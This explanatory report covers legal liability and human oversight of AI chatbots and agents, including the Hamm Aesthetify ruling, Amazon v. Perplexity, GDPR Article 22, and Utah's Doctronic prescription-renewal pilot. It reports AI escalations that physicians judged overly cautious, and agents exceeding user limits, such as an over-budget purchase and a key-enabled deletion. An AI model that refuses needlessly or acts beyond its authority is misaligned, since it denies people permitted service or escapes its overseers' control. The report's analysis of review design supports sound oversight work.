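In Germany, a company lost a similar case even though no customer had claimed a loss. The company, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, and in reply to further questions it gave them two specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Neither doctor has completed specialist training.

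After a consumer association complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to the chatbot's prompt and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. The company admitted the error but refused to sign a penalty-backed undertaking not to repeat it. The association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, with no human decision behind them, and that the material supplied to it contained no false claim about the doctors. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct under Germany's law against unfair competition, which prohibits misleading claims about a business's qualifications. Aesthetify had put the chatbot into operation, and the court took the quick repair as proof that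 the company could control what the chatbot told customers.

The company also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. The judges found no basis for this. They wrote that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have used a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, and to pay the association €260 in costs. The judges didn't have to decide what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

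According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two decisions may point to a trend in which companies are in effect strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, even if they took reasonable care. Strict liability goes further than the Canadian reasoning, since Rivers found Air Canada careless. But he didn't explain what precautions would have been enough, so companies can't rely much on the difference.

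A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars a similar defence. According to DLA Piper, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether others share the blame.

### Misstatement or contract

Neither court decided that the chatbot had made a contract. Whether there is a contract affects what a customer has to prove and how much the company owes.

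Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer that lamps can be returned within 60 days, although the written policy allows 30. The customer buys an $80 lamp and tries to return it on day 45. If the 60 days became a term of the sale, the shop has to take the lamp back and refund the $80, whether or not anyone was careless. A claim for negligent misstatement would require the customer to prove carelessness and a loss, and the loss may be close to nothing if the lamp works and is worth $80.

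If the chatbot doesn't mention the 60 days until after the sale, the customer has given nothing in return for the promise. In common-law countries that usually means there is no contract, although courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone has reasonably relied on it.

In Moffatt's case, the two routes would probably have led to about the same amount. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people where they would have been without the false statement. Rivers calculated them as the price paid minus what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare:

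```
$1,630.36 − $979.48 = $650.88
```

With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

US law has allowed software to make contracts since long before language models existed. Only New York has not adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to a message without human review. This definition fits both a simple web checkout and an AI shopping agent.

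Section 14 of the act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. If the shop's chatbot can agree to a sale, the sale doesn't fail merely because no employee saw it. The usual requirements still apply, including offer and acceptance, and the software's action must be attributable to the person it is supposed to bind.

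Section 10 of the model act makes an exception for mistakes. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers errors an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent. The individual can avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Under the model act, the individual must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it.

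A confirmation screen can therefore decide whether a mistaken purchase stands:

| What happens | Does the exception apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A customer wants one lamp but types 11 in the shop's chat, and the shop's system places the order at once | Yes, if the customer meets the other conditions |
| The system first shows "11 lamps, $880" and lets the customer change the number | No |
| The customer asks their own shopping agent for one lamp, and the agent orders 11 | Doubtful, because the customer made no error in dealing with the shop's system |
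| The shop's agent offers the $80 lamp for $8 | No, because the exception protects individuals who make an error, not businesses |

Where the exception doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake may still help, but its requirements are usually harder to meet. For example, a shop that lists an obviously wrong price may be able to get out of the sale if the customer must have noticed the error.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the exception more broadly, to cover purchases by a consumer's own agent. That would be sensible, since the consumer may have had even less chance to catch the mistake. But the wording doesn't fit these purchases well, and a merchant can argue that the error is for the customer to resolve with the company that supplied the agent. Anyone building a shopping agent should assume that its mistakes may bind the user.

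The screen only has to give the customer an opportunity to correct the error, even if it does little to help people notice it. Hossain and colleagues found in their experiment that people often approve a bad request even when the screen shows its exact details. A screen can therefore protect the shop in court without doing much to protect the customer, although a court might not count a correction link that is nearly impossible to find.

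A company can't remove this protection in its terms and conditions. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum says that a clause making the consumer solely liable for the system's errors would not override the rule.

### Actual and apparent authority

When a human employee makes a deal, courts ask whether the employee had authority to make it. The employee has actual authority if the employer told them they could make the deal, or led them to believe so. They have apparent authority if something the employer said or did leads the customer to reasonably believe that the employee may make the deal.

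A sales assistant whose manager has privately forbidden discounts has no actual authority to give one. But if the store puts the assistant behind a desk marked "Price adjustments", a customer who gets 10% off can probably hold the store to it.

These rules were written for people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. A court may therefore attribute a chatbot's promise directly to the company, as it would the words on a web page, or apply the authority rules by analogy. Either way, a limit the customer can't see gives the company little protection.

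Suppose the shop's system prompt forbids the chatbot to promise refunds above $50, but the chatbot promises a customer $80 in a window headed "Returns and refunds". The customer has never seen the prompt and has good reason to think the window is the place to arrange a refund. That belief would be harder to defend if the heading were "Ask about our policies" and a line beside it stated that only staff can approve refunds. A customer who had spent an hour talking the chatbot into selling a $400 lamp for $1 would also find it hard to defend the belief that the shop had agreed to the sale.

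The same problem arises on the buyer's side. A user might tell a shopping agent to spend no more than $300 on a flight, and the agent might buy one for $340. The airline sees a logged-in customer with a valid card and cannot know about the limit. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends protocols that show the other party what the user has authorised, as signed payment mandates do. It also recommends logs that record what the agent did and why, which could help a company prove that the user had authorised a purchase.

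### When the merchant refuses

A user's authority may not be enough if the other party doesn't want to deal with an agent. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been disputing this since November 2025.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and the assistant did not identify itself to websites in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

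On 9 March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission did not change that. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

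The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) based the decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to the company's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's own machine communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool.

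Smith also reasoned that, because the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, a ruling for Amazon could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

The appeals court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a merchant's refusal. It limited the ruling to the facts before it and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers that the product's design decided the case. A developer might lose if its agent runs on the developer's own servers and contacts the merchant from there.

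Contract claims can be costly too. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn, won an important appeal under the hacking law in 2022 but then lost on the claim that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. It accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw's Kit Yona reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to its terms of service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

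The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, alleging that the company had misled the appeals court and that evidence from its own servers contradicted its statements. The case is ongoing. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

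A deployer can't treat a working login as permission. The merchant's terms may still forbid the agent, even if the user's password opens the account and the user has approved the purchase. Because the user agreed to those terms, the user may be the one who loses the account.

### Scores that count as decisions

In decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, the person affected often never deals with the software. One organisation's model produces a score, another organisation acts on it, and each can claim that the other made the decision.

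Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions about people that are made solely by automated processing. It applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example, but a decision about an $80 refund will rarely be significant enough.

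Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human look at the case, to give their side and to contest the outcome. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself include suitable safeguards.

The most important judgment on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for information about the score and asked it to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

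The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was insufficient.

The judges wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would then have to ask the bank how the score came about, but the bank usually wouldn't know, and SCHUFA, which would know, would have no duty to explain. The ruling puts that duty on the company that has the information. It also means that a company that supplies scores can be making decisions under Article 22 even if it doesn't refuse anyone a loan itself.

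In a judgment of 27 February 2025, the same court explained what applicants can ask for. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

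In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for a lender to automate refusals, but it wouldn't settle when a score counts as the decision, which was the question in the SCHUFA case. The existing text applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

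The United Kingdom has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the general restriction on solely automated decisions with broad permission. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. People must be able to get an explanation, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

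### Fully automated administrative acts

An official decision can bind someone even if it is wrong. In German law, an authority that decides an individual case, for example by setting a fee or granting a permit, issues an administrative act. The act takes effect when the person receives it. Unless its defects are serious enough to make it void, it stays in effect until someone withdraws or overturns it. The person usually has only a month to object. A computer that sends out a wrong assessment may therefore determine what someone owes without calling a tool or making a payment.

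Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automated means, but only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law leaves open what to do, such as whether to allow a street festival. A margin of assessment is room for judgement about whether a legal requirement is met, as when an examiner grades an essay.

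A fee set by a table could meet the second condition. The law requires somebody to exercise discretion over the festival permit, so the permit could not meet that condition even if a model predicted the officials' decisions perfectly.

Taxes and social benefits have their own rules. A tax office can assess a return automatically unless something about it needs an official's attention. The return includes a field for anything the taxpayer thinks a person should consider, and filling it in takes the case out of full automation. The taxpayer can therefore require human confirmation, which few customer systems allow. Under the general procedure act, authorities that use automated systems must also consider relevant facts that someone reports and the system would otherwise miss.

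Section 35a does not prevent officials from using software to draft decisions that they then make themselves. If officials sign every draft without reading it, the decisions are human in form only. The rule is therefore easy to get around unless someone checks how officials work.

### Keeping an output advisory

Deployers have three main ways to keep an output from binding them: a disclaimer, a limit on what the system may agree to, and a person who makes the final decision. All three can fail if the deployer treats the output as final.

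A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is weak protection. The Hamm court did not accept that consumers discount a chatbot's answers, and Rivers did not expect Moffatt to check one page of a website against another. The Future of Privacy Forum says that a clause placing all responsibility on the user may be too one-sided to enforce. A disclaimer is more likely to work if it is specific and appears with the statement it qualifies. For example, the shop's chatbot could write: "This is an estimate. You'll have a refund only once our staff confirm it by email." The shop then has to send those emails, because if it spends a year paying out whatever the chatbot promises, customers will have good reason to treat the promise as final.

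Some statements are better not left to the model. The shop could have ordinary code insert the return period from its written policy, just as code can fill in the order number for a refund. Aesthetify's filter similarly blocks a word the chatbot does not need. The Hamm court held that even under a more lenient standard the company should have prevented the false answer before launch, since patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. A deployer can list such questions in an afternoon and test the chatbot on them.

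Limits on an AI's authority need to be visible to the other party or enforced by the system that completes the deal, and a cap in the prompt is neither. Even if the checkout refuses any discount above 10%, a shop's chatbot can still promise 30%, and the customer may have a claim. The shop should therefore also state the cap next to the chat.

A score reviewed by a human is advisory only if the reviewer can realistically reach a different result. European data protection regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic. The EU's AI Act sets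 separate oversight duties for high-risk systems.

Suppose a lender's staff review 1,000 applications that fall below the cut-off score and approve four. Their 99.6% agreement with the score doesn't prove that they draw strongly on it, since the other 996 applicants might have been poor risks anyway. Their working conditions are more informative. Staff who get through 40 files an hour have 90 seconds for each. If they see only the score, they have no basis for a different decision. And most will learn to refuse if they must justify every approval in writing but can refuse with one click.

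The lender could test whether reviewers simply follow the score by planting files in which it is based on an obvious mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. If reviewers refuse those applicants too, the lender will struggle to argue that its staff make the decisions.

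## Widening authority in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to hand over a medical decision to an AI system openly and in stages. On 6 January 2026 the state announced that a system made by Doctronic, an online healthcare company, would handle prescription renewals. Under the plan, physicians will at first approve every renewal before it goes out, later check renewals afterwards, and eventually check only a sample.

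### What the system may do

Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber to authorise a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends that requirement for 12 months. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state's licensing division will take no action against Doctronic while the company keeps to the terms, but patients can still sue over any harm. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

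The system may renew 192 listed drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, a legal category that covers drugs people are likely to abuse. A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
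3. The software asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent changes in health and whether the drug is working.
4. It recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician themselves.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, in advance | After a physician approves it |
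| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | As soon as the AI authorises it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | As soon as the AI authorises it |

In phase two, the AI's decision itself renews the prescription. Physicians still review every case, but only after the renewal has gone out. If they find a bad renewal, they have to reach the pharmacy before the patient collects the drug, or reach the patient before they take it.

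The table follows the agreement, but press accounts give different terms. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports 250 advance reviews for each class of drug.

Some early reports also suggested that no doctor was involved. Becker's, citing Politico, wrote that AI was renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", though it mentioned the initial reviews further down. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called Doctronic the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. These descriptions fit phase two or three. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) correctly reported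 that human oversight would come first and autonomy later.

About three months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, in which a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. So after nine months, either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the state had kept advance review longer than the plan required. The original 12 months ended in late October, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

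### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations and asked for more information, such as laboratory results, in the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

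The sample was small, but scaling the percentages to 1,000 requests makes them easier to compare:

| What happened | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

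A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal was wrong. The state's office reported in the spring that the disagreements it had seen carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But under phase two, all 65 patients whose first physician asked for more information could already have had the drug.

The 97% is the weaker of the two agreement figures. Second physicians reviewed the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, and a second opinion on those cases can only raise the agreement rate. A fair test would also send the second physicians some of the renewals that the first had approved. The State of Utah told the medical licensing board in a presentation that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That comparison is more useful, provided the second reviewers don't know what the AI or the first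 physician decided.

The data came from Doctronic's own physicians. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, had criticised the pilot in March for lacking plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's data sheet describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would help patients whose requests the AI escalates needlessly, but the published results would not cover the retuned system.

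### What a clean record shows

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of a clean record in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

| Renewals reviewed | Highest compatible rate with no serious error | With one serious error |
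| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A service that handled 100,000 renewals a year could therefore pass phase one with no serious errors and still make 1,200 serious errors a year afterward. If it had first handled 1,000 cases without a serious error, it could still make 300 a year.

Phase one may give less evidence than the first row suggests. It covers 250 patients, and if each makes one request and the AI recommends renewal for 72% of them, physicians see only 180 recommended renewals. A clean record in 180 cases is compatible with a true serious error rate as high as about 1.7%. The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, a clean record in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.4%. The requests for more information in 9% of cases suggest that Doctronic's physicians weren't approving everything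 automatically, but measuring how many errors they miss would require test cases with planted errors.

The drugs on the list also carry very different risks. A mistaken renewal of vitamin E rarely matters, while a patient who is bleeding internally could die if they keep taking apixaban. If 12 of the first 250 patients take blood thinners, finding no errors in their renewals would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 22% for those drugs. The arrangement Becker's described, with 250 reviews per class of drug, would have given much better evidence about the dangerous classes.

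### Choosing a comparison

Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on what would happen to the same patients without the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the pilot with existing practice. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, using only the pharmacy's records. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. In primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests without examining each one closely.

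These comparisons weaken the case for judging the AI against a physician who knows the patient and has the full record. But the office concedes that they aren't conclusive. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. And Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term treatment, where earlier test results and blood pressure readings matter most.

The office also notes that there is little precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal. Without a measured error rate for clinicians, nobody can tell whether the AI's is higher or lower. If physicians made serious errors in 0.5% of renewals, showing that the AI was no worse would take about 600 cases without a serious error, more than twice the number in phase one. Utah could measure the physicians' rate by having them review a sample of the same requests, with the same information, before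 they see the AI's recommendation.

Without AI renewals, some patients would run out of their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking drugs as prescribed. For someone who can't get an appointment for two months, an AI renewal with a small risk of error may be much safer than stopping a blood pressure drug. It would take data to know how many of Doctronic's patients are in that position, and in the spring the state had no robust evidence on the pilot's benefits.

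### The licensing board's call for suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

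The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. They said Doctronic must show consistent safety before phase two, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also invited the board, whose role is advisory, to review the data with them.

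The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't address the board's main objection, which applies fully once physicians stop approving renewals in advance. The May memorandum has a similar gap. It recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth visit, partly because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Another reason it gives is that physicians already review every renewal in phase one. That will no longer be true in phase two, so the state should reconsider the recommendation before it lets the pilot advance.

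The dispute changed the pilot. After board members raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For blood thinners, it proposed screening questions before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days and a physician visit at about day 90. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. The state later told the board that it had updated the liability terms and removed one drug, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) puts the number at two. The office and the board now have a joint working group.

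### Entry criteria

Doctronic's agreement lists three benchmarks for phase one: how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy successfully. It sets no pass mark for any of them. The approval rate is a poor measure of safety, since a less cautious system would score higher.

Utah's later agreements are more specific. Nolla Health's app, which began prescribing acne creams and gels in October, must reach 95% agreement with physicians and miss no "hard stop", a case where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. The state must then approve the move to the next phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

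A pass mark also needs a rule for counting agreement. Doctronic would fail a 95% test on the first physician's answers (91%) but pass if agreement with either physician counted (97%). The number of cases matters too. HealthDay reports that Nolla's first phase covers 100 patients. With one prescription each, a system with a long-run agreement rate of 91% would still reach 95% about one time in ten. If ten of the 100 patients met a hard stop, catching all ten would still be compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 26%. That may be tolerable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, but not for blood thinners.

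### Stopping rules and sampling

The state can end Doctronic's pilot at any time and for any reason, but no particular number of errors obliges it to act. A stopping rule would fix that number in advance, before anyone has an interest in explaining an error away. Suppose physicians review 1,000 renewals in phase two and notice every serious error. The table gives the chance that each rule would halt the phase:

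| True rate of serious errors | Halt at the first error | Halt at the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 39% | 9% |
| 0.3% | 95% | 80% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Halting at the first error would often interrupt a system that makes only one serious error in 2,000 renewals. Halting only at the second error would give a system with six times that error rate a one-in-five chance of finishing the phase. For a drug that can kill, the first rule seems better, because a false alarm only means some extra advance review while physicians investigate.

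Phase three would detect problems much more slowly. With 1,000 renewals a month and a serious error rate of 0.3%, a 5% sample has about a 14% chance of including an error in any month. It would take 20 months to have a 95% chance of finding even one, and about 60 errors would have occurred by then. Doubling the sample would halve both the time and the number of errors. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner. It would also help to sample riskier drugs more heavily. For example, physicians could review every blood thinner renewal and only a few vitamin renewals.

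### Independent data and a way back

A company seeking to advance to the next phase shouldn't be the only source of evidence for advancing. Doctronic employs or contracts the physicians who judge its system, and it saves money on every review it can drop. For Nolla, the licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. Outsiders also need to know which phase a pilot is in. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to publish the current phase and the dates of any changes in their quarterly reports, which should prevent confusion like that after Doctronic's launch.

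If the state halts a later phase, physicians have to resume reviewing every renewal in advance. At five minutes each, 1,000 renewals a month take 83 hours of physicians' time, while a 5% sample takes about four. A company that has cut its reviewing staff to match the sample can't resume full review immediately, so the plan should require it to keep enough physicians on call or send patients to another provider. Shorter supplies also limit the harm if the system turns out to have been renewing a drug unsafely. A patient with a 30-day supply will need another renewal within a month, while one with a 90-day supply could go on taking the drug for three.

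## Who sets these choices, and how they drift

Utah's agreement with Doctronic at least records who approves which renewals and when that changes, although the licensing board's members learned of it only after launch. A company that connects an agent to its systems may have no comparable document. The agent's permissions then depend on settings that several parties control, and one party can often change a setting without telling the others.

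### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | Where its control ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | How readily the model stops to ask | In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer |
| Product maker | The starting settings and what each setting covers | An administrator can choose different ones |
| Deployer's administrators | Settings that users can't change | A user can run other software with the same key |
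| User | The mode, standing rules and interruptions | An administrator can make the product ignore the user's rules |
| Owner of the system acted upon | Which requests the system accepts | The owner usually can't tell whether the key's holder intended a request |
| Regulator | Minimum duties | The duties cover only some systems |

Developers can train a model to pause, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

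The product maker can change what a user's rule covers after the user has written it. Claude Code supports add-ons called mods, and in one update Anthropic exempted mods' tool calls from permission prompts, even if the user has an "ask" rule. In the same update, Anthropic let mods written by Claude switch on without asking the user in auto mode or when the user has bypassed permission checks. "Never" rules still apply to mods, and Anthropic enforces them in every mode, including bypass. A user who relies on "ask" rules therefore has to keep reading the release notes to know what those rules cover.

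Anthropic lets a company's administrators distribute managed settings, which user and project settings cannot override. Administrators can use them to turn off bypass mode and make Claude Code ignore all permission rules written by users. They can also use them to reduce the number of permission prompts. Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

When a company installs managed settings on its laptops, the operating system can stop employees from editing them. But Anthropic notes that these settings don't reach sessions running on Anthropic's servers, so a company that runs sessions in both places also needs settings delivered from a server.

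Users can also accept permissions that a stranger wrote. The maintainer of a repository can include a settings file that allows certain commands, and those rules take effect after a single confirmation that the user trusts the project.

None of these settings limits what a key can do outside the product. *Claude Code admin controls*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI, points out that managed settings can't stop someone who controls a machine from using a different program, and can't withdraw authority that a key already gives. But the owner of the receiving system can refuse a request no matter which program sends it. At PocketOS, the deletion went through because Railway accepted the key.

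Insurers could add their own conditions, such as separate backups or a cap on unapproved payments. But so far they have little information for pricing an agent's failures, and it is often unclear which party would be liable.

### How much autonomy users give

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, used two sets of data. The first came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

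Growing trust is only one possible explanation for this. The two figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to skip approvals from the start. Another possible reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users who wanted fewer prompts first had to change the settings.

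Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That fits the data, but an interruption may come after the action that mattered, and it is not necessarily a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

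The second dataset was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Researchers couldn't inspect the calls themselves for privacy reasons, so they had Claude read each call, along with its instructions and the conversation so far, and classify it. By Claude's classification, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

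The 73% probably overstates oversight, partly because someone can be involved without approving anything. When Anthropic checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. However, it couldn't see later reviews in a customer's own software, so the bound applies only to involvement visible in the call and its context.

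Human involvement also decreased as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

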